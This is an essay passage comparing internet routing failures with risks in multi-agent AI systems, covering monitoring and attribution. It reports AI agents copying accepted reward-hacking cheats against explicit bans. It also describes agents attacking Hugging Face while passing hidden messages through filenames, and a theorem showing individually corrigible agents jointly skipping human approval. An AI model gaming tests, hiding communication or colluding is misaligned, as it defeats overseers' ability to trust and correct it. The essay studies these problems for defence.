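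They also argue that accident rates contradict Perrow's classification of industries. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flights rarely crash. Mining ranks low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

Amazon's outage supports Perrow's view of backup devices, because it could not have happened without five mechanisms that engineers had added for reliability. But Leveson and colleagues are more convincing on whether such accidents are inevitable. Gao and Rexford's conditions are the sort of constraint that Leveson's theory recommends, and they rule out a class of routing conflicts without adding equipment.

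Neither remedy transfers easily to the internet. The internet is already modular, in that each network has its own owner and policies, but a malformed attribute still crossed those boundaries within minutes. Leveson's constraints need somebody to enforce them. Facebook or Optus could enforce them internally, but separate networks have only custom to rely on, and an operator can forget to follow it.

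### Outages as a selected sample

Leveson and colleagues also criticise studies that chose organisations for their excellent safety records and then credited the organisations' practices. Such studies cannot show that the practices produced the records, because organisations with poor records may have done the same things. The same criticism applies to any collection of famous outages, which cannot show how often compliant routers cause outages.

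Routing usually works, under much the same rules that spread the AS 7007 routes. Mahajan and colleagues found that most misconfigurations do not affect connectivity, and protective rules have presumably prevented many outages that nobody recorded. The cases therefore show how components that follow their rules can cause a large failure, but not how often this happens.

The rarity of these failures is only partly reassuring when components share a threshold. But the objection that they are rare also applies to the agent experiments, because Anthropic's figures for the job queue come from one run and Krishnan's false record was hard to produce.

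### Cheating that spreads by example

A router's neighbours can change its routes but not its rules. For example, the networks that accepted AS 7007's routes did not start breaking up other networks' prefixes themselves. AI agents, by contrast, can pick up behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found this with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments and fixed the design, sample size and predictions of each in advance, which gives less reason to suspect selective reporting. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

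Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if the task was impossible. In the team experiments, agents could usually also open a record of their teammates' code, often with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

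| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so these agents were doing more than forwarding.

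Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. One sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, although they had seen no other agent do it. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even cheats that had been rejected. Both effects probably matter.

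That sentence also shows why compliance is harder to define for agents than for routers. The agents had an explicit ban and a description of what the system would accept, and these suggested different actions. A router's settings determine which rule takes priority, while an agent has to interpret its instructions. Here the ban was clear enough that agents that cheated were not compliant, but compliance would be harder to judge if the instructions were vaguer.

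Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Imitation may not explain the whole gap, because in a separate test some agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail.

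The habit did not last when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty.

Agents can also notice a problem and stop, whereas the base BGP protocol gives routers no way to do this when a false route is correctly formed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the record carried no labels, even gpt-5.6-luna was influenced more by honest agents than by cheaters. A warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18, while a chat message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated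 despite them.

These results come from programming tasks with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The network results also cover only one model, and Opus 5.5's record suggests that other models could behave very differently.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

A group can also escape human control without any agent imitating another. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible on their own may not be corrigible as a group.

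In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which the agent does not know. Its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. This holds exactly when

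|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An uncertain agent gains from the person's knowledge. A confident agent has less to learn and more to lose from the person's mistakes.

For example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent working alone will wait if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each would wait if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table gives the value that each agent expects, with agent 1 first:

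| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whatever agent 2 does. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone, and the manager has no say in it. Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

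The formula for a single agent explains the change. If agent 2 launches, agent 1's decision adds (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂, which is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is now 0.32 / 2 = 0.16, well below 0.384.

If the values of the two actions simply add together, agent 1's decision adds u₁ whatever agent 2 does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents then form a corrigible group, however many there are. But a small departure from additivity can break this result. Suppose running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone, but if the other agent launches, it expects to add 0.55 and so launches too.

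This resembles a routing policy conflict, but the networks in BAD GADGET have conflicting route preferences, while both advertising agents have the same goal, the company's profit, and disagree only about the facts. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to the stuck backup link. Two countries' cyber-defence systems can settle on waiting, which is worth 6 to each, or on acting at once, which is worth 3.

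The result is a theorem about idealised agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs. It shows that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee human control of a group. The proof does not establish whether language models weigh their options this way.

### An old problem or a new one

Many engineers would recognise most of this as a familiar distributed-systems problem. In the SiliconANGLE article, Vaccaro notes that engineers already limit such failures by introducing changes in stages and restricting how much each one can affect, but expects agents to leave them less time to react. The dining philosophers experiment supports the engineers' view, since an old remedy for deadlock also worked on AI agents.

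People who think agent networks pose a new problem point to how agents respond to each other's output. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used filenames as a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with weaker refusals, and Anderson thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can encourage each other to misbehave than that they can corrupt well-behaved agents.

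Anderson also warns that one feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, could change the behaviour of every agent that reads it. This would be correlated action, as at Optus. An engineer can look up a router's limit in advance, but nobody can yet list the inputs that would change a model's behaviour.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* adds that agents can learn and rewrite themselves as they work, so test results may soon be out of date. The worldwide collapse it describes is fictional. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, also rely on invented scenarios, such as trading agents that destabilise an electricity market by acting alike. There is still little evidence of large accidental cascades among agents in everyday use.

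The older view works well for agents that follow their instructions, since the same four mechanisms affect them and some of the same remedies help. It does not cover Vaid's results, in which agents followed or broke their rules depending on what their neighbours had done. Gao and Rexford could prove that routing settles because they treated each router's rules as fixed. A similar proof for agents would require them to keep following their rules after reading each other's work.

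## Monitoring a network that no single party can see

Without a proof that a group of agents will stay stable, people have to detect failures as they happen. Internet operators have long had to do the same. Each can inspect only its own routers, so they rely on a shared record built from volunteers' data.

### Route collectors

A route collector is a server that opens BGP sessions with routers in other networks and records what they send. It carries no traffic. The two main public systems are RouteViews, run by a team at the University of Oregon, and RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS). Their collectors store periodic snapshots of each router's whole table and every update in between, with its time of arrival. Anyone can rebuild a router's table as it stood at a given minute by taking the last snapshot before that minute and applying the updates up to that point in order.

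A collector receives routes from routers called vantage points. Each sends only the routes it has selected as best, so the record omits the alternatives it rejected. Many send only some of their selected routes. In APNIC's *All the new things* (2026), the RouteViews team reports that it receives full tables from 277 networks, or about one in 300 of the internet's autonomous systems. The team looks for networks that are well connected in their region, and in 2025 it added collectors in cities such as Lagos and Jakarta to cover more of the internet's edge.

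The location of the vantage points matters because, by custom, a network announces a peer's routes only to its customers. If two regional providers peer with each other, their link appears only in their own tables and those of the networks below them, so a collector fed by a large carrier above them will not record it. Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points*, found that 1.3% of autonomous systems hosted a vantage point for either system in 2023, with central networks over-represented. In their simulation of an internet of 600 networks, vantage points in a randomly chosen 1.3% of networks recorded only about 5% of the links between peers.

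The simulated map may differ from the real one, which nobody has in full. But Alfroy and colleagues also compared the public record with data from bgp.tools, which collects routes privately from about 1,000 routers. The private data included 192,000 links missing from the public record but lacked 401,000 that the public record contained. A false route that spreads only among a few networks at the edge could be missing from both.

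### From a changed route to an alert

A detector compares each new route with earlier routes to the same prefix. *Enhancing BGP Security by Understanding BGP's Language with LLMs* (2025) works through a case from 16 April 2021, when the Indian operator Vodafone Idea announced 24.152.117.0/24, a prefix that belonged to another network. The path through AS 2497 changed as follows:

| | AS path |
|---|---|
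| Before | 2497 174 28598 263362 263362 263362 270497 |
| After | 2497 9498 55410 55410 55410 |

The last number is the origin, the network that claims to hold the prefix. It changed from the rightful holder, AS 270497, to Vodafone Idea's AS 55410. The repeated numbers come from prepending, in which a network adds its own number several times to make a path longer and less attractive. The false path was still shorter, with five entries compared with seven in the true path, so a router without other preferences would have chosen it.

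The paper's system, BGPShield, handles such a change in three steps:

1. It scores the difference between the old path and the new one. It represents each network as a list of numbers based on several sources of data, and similar networks should get similar numbers. Swapping one large carrier for another should therefore score lower than replacing the whole end of a path.
2. It decides whether the change is anomalous.
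3. It combines the results from several vantage points before raising an alert.

A simpler detector could record the origins seen for each prefix over the past ten days and raise an alert whenever a new origin appears. That would catch Vodafone Idea's announcement but miss many leaks, because a leaked route usually keeps its true origin. In the 2019 leak, Cloudflare still appeared as the origin of its prefixes. The path was implausible in the middle, where a metals company carried traffic between large networks. To recognise this, a detector needs data on which networks are customers of which. Contracts are private, so researchers infer these relationships from the recorded paths, and the inferences can be wrong.

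Attackers can also evade origin checks by keeping the correct origin and falsifying another part of the path. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that began in June by announcing 13 small blocks of Chinese carriers' addresses with a false origin. In July they instead kept the carriers' real AS numbers at the end of the path and inserted AS 402425 in front, as though it were the carriers' provider. One snapshot contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with such paths.

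### False alarms

Many unusual routes are legitimate. For example, Valadon, who worked on two open-source tools for detecting hijacks, notes that a company protecting clients from floods of malicious traffic may announce their prefixes for them. Operators also change routes for maintenance or to balance traffic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) warns that public services such as Cloudflare Radar publish inferences from algorithms, not confirmed incidents, and that many of their alerts turn out to be benign.

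Real incidents are also rare compared with ordinary changes, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, suppose a detector examines a million changes a day, of which ten are harmful. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,010 alerts, and about 99% of them are false.

Some false alarms come from the vantage points. APNIC's *Noisy routers* (2026) analyses 13 years of RouteViews data and finds that the busiest 5% of vantage points sent 56% of the 2.6 trillion updates. One sent up to 2.93 billion in a day. Nearly all the prefixes that looked extremely unstable at two collectors looked stable at the others. The likely cause was a faulty or misconfigured router somewhere along the path, so it would usually have been wrong to attribute the instability to the prefix's owner in an alert.

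A detector can avoid many such errors by requiring several vantage points to agree, but it will then miss false routes that reach only one of them. ThousandEyes describes a case in which only one RIS vantage point reported suspicious routes, which could have been real or the result of a malfunction at that vantage point. Checking less often can also cause a monitor to miss short events. Some of the events that ThousandEyes recorded lasted only two to five minutes, so a monitor that sampled every 15 minutes could have missed them.

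An operator can often tell whether an alert was real, because its staff know what happened inside their own network. In the RIPE Labs article *Would You Have Noticed?*, Motaali (2026) used this kind of check to test a detector that relies on public RIS data. The detector was tried on the 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal and in a blind test with one network's operations team. It worked within one network but not across networks of different shapes.

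A tool meant to monitor the whole internet is seriously limited if it uses the same threshold for every network. A carrier with thousands of customers produces route changes all day, while a university with two providers may produce hardly any, so a threshold that suits one will be wrong for the other. A detector probably needs a separate baseline for each network, and help from the people who run that network.

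### A cable fault off Pakistan

Even a perfect record of routes can miss a disruption that users notice. On 18 November 2026, the submarine cable SEA-ME-WE 5 developed a fault about 11 kilometres off Pakistan's coast. Cloudflare measured a drop of up to 36% in the country's web traffic. BGPKIT's *What BGP shows during the 2026-11-18 SMW5 cable fault* (2026) compares this drop with routing data from RouteViews and RIS.

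The study followed 8,896 Pakistani prefixes through the day. All but two stayed visible to at least half their usual number of collectors. One of the two recovered that evening, and the other disappeared for the rest of the day. A monitor that counted missing prefixes would have found almost nothing.

The number of announcements changed far more. Paths through Transworld, a Pakistani provider that used the cable, appeared in 14.4 million announcements, compared with a median of 3.8 million over the previous 13 days. During the main period of disruption, Transworld's rate was typically 6.8 times its normal level for the time of day. The rate for two Pakistani networks that did not use Transworld stayed slightly below normal, so a general fault in the collectors is unlikely to explain the increase.

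Transworld was also prepending its own number 19 times as often as usual, mostly on routes through Cogent and Telecom Italia Sparkle, two of the large carriers that connect it to the rest of the world. This made those routes less attractive for incoming traffic without withdrawing them. BGPKIT considers the pattern consistent with a provider moving traffic to other links, which is what Pakistan's telecommunications regulator said was happening.

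Large transit networks normally keep their routes up when one cable fails, because they are supposed to have enough capacity on other cables (Bhatia, 2025, *Can we detect submarine cable cuts from BGP routing table?*). A BGP announcement indicates that a network can deliver traffic to a prefix, but not how much or how quickly. Detecting the lost capacity required measuring the traffic itself.

Monitoring AI agents has the same difficulty. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, a monitor that counted active agents could have reported a healthy group, although hardly any jobs got through.

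### Why every agent's log can look normal

A company that deploys an agent can record the agent's instructions, its actions and their results. But one agent's record often doesn't show that other agents were doing the same thing, which is what makes its action harmful. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents created a branch called "mvp-game-loop", each action looked sensible in its own log, and the conflict was visible only to someone who compared the logs.

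Synchronized requests can be just as hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 agents, each belonging to a different company, may each send up to ten requests a minute to the same service. If they spread their requests evenly, the service receives at most about 167 a second. If they all send their first request in the first second of each minute, it receives 1,000 in that second. Every agent stays within its limit in both cases, so a company that checks only its own agent's compliance has no reason to investigate.

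A population-level monitor would look for patterns across all the agents. Three kinds of measurement would cover most of the failures they share with routers.

The monitor would compare the total number of requests reaching a shared resource with the work that resource completes. In the job queue, the system accepted one request in about 20,500. A falling share of accepted requests would reveal congestion even while every agent was still running.

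**Similarity of actions.** One measure is the chance that two randomly chosen agents did the same thing. If Anthropic's other 12 agents all chose different branch names, that chance was 35%. Failures can also be similar. If each of n agents fails on a given day with probability p, and any two agents' failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the daily number of failures is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

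With 100 agents and a 5% daily failure rate, the average is five failures a day regardless of how correlated the failures are. However, the standard deviation is about 2.2 if the agents fail independently and about 9.9 if the correlation ρ is 0.2. Daily totals for the group can therefore reveal dependence that the average failure rate does not show. Correlations that appear only in rare emergencies, like the one at Optus, would still go undetected until the first emergency.

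**Dependence on shared services.** The monitor would count how many agents rely on the same model, cloud region or database, which can warn of a risk before anything fails. The count is hard to complete because an agent's log lists the services it calls but not the services those depend on. For example, many people affected by Amazon's 2025 outage had probably never heard of DynamoDB, the database service where it began.

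All three would produce false alarms. A thousand agents that install the same security update within an hour are behaving very similarly, but probably correctly. Motaali's result suggests that a baseline built from programming agents may not suit agents that trade or book travel.

### Data from competing firms

A single company can take these measurements for its own agents. For agents with many owners, the companies would have to share data that their rivals could use:

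| Measurement | What each firm would share | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Request rates | Times, services contacted and number of requests | How much business the firm has, and when |
| Similarity of actions | Types of action and their times, in a common format | What the firm's customers are working on |
| Shared dependence | The models, cloud regions and services its agents use | The firm's suppliers and weak points |

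Internet routing is easier to observe than a network of AI agents because route announcements are public by design. A network announces a prefix so that other networks will send traffic to it, and sending the same announcement to a route collector reveals little more. But operators still keep their contracts and policies private. Most messages between agents are meant for a limited audience. They can contain medical details, unreleased code or a customer's negotiating position, and their owners have no commercial reason to publish them.

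In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of security in agent systems, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) draw a related distinction between closed groups under unified control and open systems in which agents from many developers work together. For open systems they propose standard protocols, a way to register and find agents, checks on the resources agents use, and shared governance and oversight. Without registration, a monitor could not tell whether two records concerned the same agent. These are design principles, and a working system would also need firms willing to supply the data. The measurements of agent groups described so far come from experiments in which the researchers ran all the agents themselves, as Anthropic and Vaid did, so they are closer to the ARPANET's control centre than to RouteViews.

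Firms would have to disclose less in incident reports than in continuous logs, since they would share details only after something had gone wrong. Network operators have relied on such reports for decades. MAI explained the 1997 leak on a public mailing list, and operators compared their error logs in 2025. But companies choose what to reveal in voluntary reports, and Facebook never explained the bug in its audit tool. Compulsory reports can also be wrong at first. Optus's first count of failed emergency calls was less than a tenth of its later one. Reports also arrive too late to stop a cascade, and they would omit any case in which no firm noticed that its agents had contributed, which would also make it difficult to assign responsibility.

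### Privacy and what it conceals

Firms could reduce the risk by sharing counts instead of messages, or by sending records to an independent body that publishes only totals. They could also replace each branch name or web address with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input. A monitor could then count matches without reading the originals. Hashing protects long, unusual values better than common ones, because anyone can calculate the hashes of likely names and compare them. Records can also be hard to delete. Wibowo and Polyzos note that some databases used for agents' memory only mark a record as deleted until a resource-intensive clean-up removes it. A log copied across several firms would be even harder to erase.

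With less detail, a monitor can also distinguish fewer causes. A record of prices alone might look much the same with or without a private channel in Anthropic's pricing game. Recording the official message channel would not always identify the cause either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages for each other in filenames.

Monitoring should probably start with the operators of shared services. A code repository or a booking site receives requests from the agents of every firm that uses it, so it can measure total load and detect identical actions without asking the firms for anything. Like a vantage point in internet routing, it has only a local view. It may also be unable to identify which requests come from AI agents or which agents run on the same model, but firms could add this information to each request without revealing the content of any message.

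Whoever keeps such a record would have to decide whether agents may read it, because many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A public log meant to detect cheating could spread it by showing agents which cheats had worked.

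## Attributing a failure that many components helped to cause

A shared record can establish what happened without settling who was responsible. Route collectors recorded the hijack of YouTube on 24 February 2008 minute by minute. The main events are hardly in dispute, but the people involved disagreed about whose fault it was.

### Two hours without YouTube

Pakistan's government wanted to block a video that it considered insulting to Islam. *Pakistan's Internet has a bad weekend*, by an OpenNet Initiative contributor who signed as sally (2008), dates the blocking order to 22 February. *Internet Routing Insecurity* (McPherson, 2008) reports that the telecommunications regulator's letter named one web address and three IP addresses. All three IP addresses were in 208.65.153.0/24, which YouTube announced only as part of 208.65.152.0/22, a larger block of 1,024 addresses.

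Pakistan Telecom (AS 17557) carried out the order by creating a route for the /24 that led nowhere. The route should have stayed inside Pakistan, but it reached PCCW (AS 3491), a Hong Kong company that was one of Pakistan Telecom's providers. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* gives this timetable:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the /24, and PCCW passes it on | Routers elsewhere send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
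| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | Routers choose between the two routes, and Pakistan Telecom keeps some of the traffic |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the block as /25s | Any router that receives these sends the traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | The false path appears with an extra 17557 in it | The path is longer, so more routers prefer YouTube's |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws every prefix that originated at Pakistan Telecom | The hijack ends |

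The monitoring company Renesys found the false route in 97 networks within two minutes of its first appearance (CircleID, *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*). A minute after YouTube announced the same block, about 40 providers had dropped the false route. The two /25s helped less than the longest-match rule suggests, because only 21 of the routers feeding RIPE NCC's collectors ever received one, while 105 received the /24. McPherson explains that most providers refuse any prefix longer than a /24. If Pakistan Telecom had created routes for only the three addresses, instead of a block of 256, this filtering would probably have kept the leak small.

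Some details remain disputed. Renesys wrote that PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom, but RIPE NCC found that PCCW still carried routes from other Pakistani networks through Pakistan Telecom. Operators also argued about why some routers did not select YouTube's own /24. David Ulevitch thought YouTube's providers had not accepted it, while McPherson replied in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack* (2008) that the routers had chosen the shorter path.

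### A cause at every level

Hari Balakrishnan, in MIT's *How YouTube was "Hijacked"* (2009), a handout for students, lists several events that combined to produce the outage, including YouTube's choice of a less specific prefix. One way to compare them is to ask what would have happened without each:

| Party | Contribution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulator | Ordered a block inside Pakistan | No outage |
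| Pakistan Telecom | Let its blocking route out of the country | No outage abroad |
| PCCW | Accepted the route and passed it on | Probably no worldwide outage |
| Any one network beyond PCCW | Accepted the route from PCCW | Almost the same outage |
| YouTube | Announced the /22 but not the /24 | A smaller outage |

Under the legal but-for test, an act is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The order, the leak and PCCW's missing check all meet this test, which offers no way to rank them. The networks beyond PCCW together made the outage worldwide, but none of them meets the test individually, because a network that refused the route would have protected little more than its own customers.

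"Who caused it?" also combines four questions that need different evidence: where the route began, who let it spread, whether anyone acted deliberately, and who should be held responsible for the failure.

Routing records establish where the false route began and most of how it spread. The false paths that RIPE NCC and Renesys published end in 3491 17557, the network numbers of PCCW and Pakistan Telecom, so the route began at Pakistan Telecom and left through PCCW. Renesys adds that Pakistan Telecom originated or carried fewer than 1,000 prefixes, which suggests that PCCW could have kept a list of them. The records provide less evidence about the harm. RIPE NCC warns that its data cannot establish how many sites had their traffic diverted, and Renesys could only estimate that a little over two-thirds of the internet had received the route.

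Pakistan Telecom deliberately diverted traffic inside the country, but the worldwide effect was probably an accident. The evidence for this comes from people's accounts rather than routing data. A Pakistani official told InternetNews that nobody had intended to block YouTube abroad (*Worldwide YouTube Outage Traced to Pakistan*, 2008). McPherson seriously doubted that anyone had, and described how easily an engineer could enter the route by hand and forget that the company's routers announced all such routes to the outside. *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* (Madory, 2023) describes how telecoms in Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022 tried to block Twitter at home in the same way, and their routes escaped too.

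Responsibility for the outage depends on duties that routers don't record, such as whether a provider has a duty to people who aren't its customers to check the routes its customers announce. *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube* (Brown and Zmijewski, 2008) quotes the regulator's head, Shahzada Alam Malik, attributing YouTube's wider problems to a "malfunction" elsewhere. The government also acted through several bodies. An undated notice from the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, *PTA's Directive to block Internet Website*, apparently concerns the blocking order and lists officials from several ministries at the meeting that led to it.

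### China Telecom and the limits of the record

The main dispute about the incident of 8 April 2010 was whether it was intentional. For about 18 minutes that day, AS 23724, a China Telecom network, announced tens of thousands of prefixes that belonged to others. The monitoring group BGPmon counted about 37,000, compared with the usual 40 or so, according to eWeek. In *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, Hiran, Carlsson and Gill put the total at about 50,000 and found 43,357 in the data they combined.

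The routes carried the network's number, so their origin was clear. Some people suspected deliberate interception because the prefixes included some belonging to the US Department of Defense, and because much of the diverted traffic still reached its destination after passing through China, whereas most hijacks cut the connection. A commission reporting to the US Congress wrote that the evidence did not clearly indicate intent, but its vice chairman said that the incident's size and targets suggested some state support, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China Telecom Denies It Hijacked the Internet* (2010). China Telecom denied a hijack.

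Hiran and colleagues used public data to test the suspicion. An attacker who wanted particular traffic would have good reason to announce more specific prefixes. Excluding a few Chinese networks that the collectors covered poorly, fewer than 1% of the announced prefixes were more specific than the existing ones. The list also contained fewer American prefixes than a random sample of the internet would. Both findings are consistent with a router leaking part of its ordinary routing table.

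Ordinary routing rules can also explain how the intercepted traffic still reached its destination. In one case, AT&T chose China Telecom's route to a block of Verizon addresses because the path was shorter. Another large carrier, Level 3, kept its existing route because Verizon was its customer. China Telecom could therefore hand the traffic to Level 3, which delivered it. Both carriers made the interception possible by following their usual preferences.

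An accident is the better explanation, but the data cannot exclude an attack. McPherson suggested that the volume might have been meant to conceal a single target, and such a disguise would require a list that looks random. Hiran and colleagues conclude that measurements alone cannot distinguish a typing mistake from malice.

### Dividing one failure among three parties

The but-for test can give a strange result even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a small network, L, leaks a route to two providers, A and B, and neither filters it. The leak causes harm if at least one provider fails to filter it. If only A had filtered the route, B would still have let it through, and vice versa. Neither provider's failure was necessary for the harm, so under the test L is the only cause, even though its leak would have been harmless if both providers had filtered it.

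The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group, gives the providers a share. Add the three failures one at a time, in every possible order, and charge the harm to the failure that completes it:

| Order | Failure that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| L, A, B | A |
| L, B, A | B |
| A, L, B | L |
| A, B, L | L |
| B, L, A | L |
| B, A, L | L |

L completes the harm in four of the six orders, and each provider completes it in one. L's share is therefore two-thirds, and each provider's is one-sixth.

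With n careless providers, L completes the harm unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of every n + 1. The shares are

L: n / (n + 1)  each provider: 1 / (n(n + 1))

If only one provider is careless, its share is half. With two careless providers, each has a sixth, and with 20, each has about 0.24%. These shares are a reasonable measure of how much difference each provider made, but an odd measure of blame, because a provider's share falls when others are careless too, even though its own conduct hasn't changed.

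The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. If the order, the leak and PCCW's missing check were each necessary in 2008, the government, Pakistan Telecom and PCCW bear a third each. But suppose one engineer at Pakistan Telecom created the route and another had written the settings that exported it. If the two engineers are counted separately, each of the four parties bears a quarter, and the company's total rises from a third to a half.

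The calculation also assigns L a two-thirds share whether the incident was a typing mistake or a theft. Courts and people making moral judgements usually consider intent, whether a party could have foreseen the harm, how great a burden prevention would have been, and whether there was a duty to prevent it. The example assumed that duty from the start by describing the absence of a filter as a failure.

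### Which agent acted, and for whom

For AI agents, attribution covers two separate tasks. Causal attribution establishes which component's action produced an outcome, and principal attribution establishes which person or organisation authorised that action. The records of the YouTube incident were good for causal attribution and reasonably good for principal attribution, because an AS number can be traced to a registered organisation. The records did not identify the government that had given the order.

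With AI agents, the difficulty of the two tasks depends on who governs the agents. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so the responsible organisation is clear from the outset and the remaining work is mostly finding the cause. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. Each would normally hold only its own logs, but the rules could require them to identify their agents and cooperate after a failure. Open environments have no central authority, and an investigator may be unable to find either the agent or its owner.

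Reid and colleagues also warn that groups of agents can acquire abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. An investigator could then name the owner of every agent and still find nobody who had authorised what the group did.

### Finding the faulty step

Researchers have tried to automate causal attribution. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a language model can identify from the transcript of a failed run which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. Even large models did poorly on it at first.

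The scores have improved, but they remain too low to rely on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On short runs, averaging 9 steps, the best scores were 67% for naming the right agent and 52% for finding the right step. On long runs, averaging 29 steps, they were 82% and 39%. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many of the steps. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 long runs, so the best step score was 11 correct answers, and a single run changes it by 3.6 points.

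Specialised methods do better than plain prompting, at least for small models. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of open models. The classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Jin, Wang and colleagues also trained a system on a model's internal states in *ReCast* (2026). On *Who&When*, it beat the strongest earlier method in their comparison by 5.65 percentage points on short runs and 9.19 on long ones.

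A system can score well by finding the labelled step without diagnosing the failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs in which the researchers inserted a known error. Xu and Gao (2026) showed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that a simple classifier that read each step on its own found 95–100% of the errors in two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. In one of these systems, inserting an error also stopped the agent's written reasoning at that point, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

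Their results on another benchmark, AFTraj, suggest that inserted errors are a poor substitute for errors that agents make themselves. The language model GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one turn at a time both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier scored 66% on inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but 20% on failures that agents had produced themselves, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1.

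Answers are better when the question is narrower. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines what kind of fault made a programming run fail, for example whether the agent or the task itself was defective. The AI judge, which could run the code and its tests, reached an agreement of 0.83 with people, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

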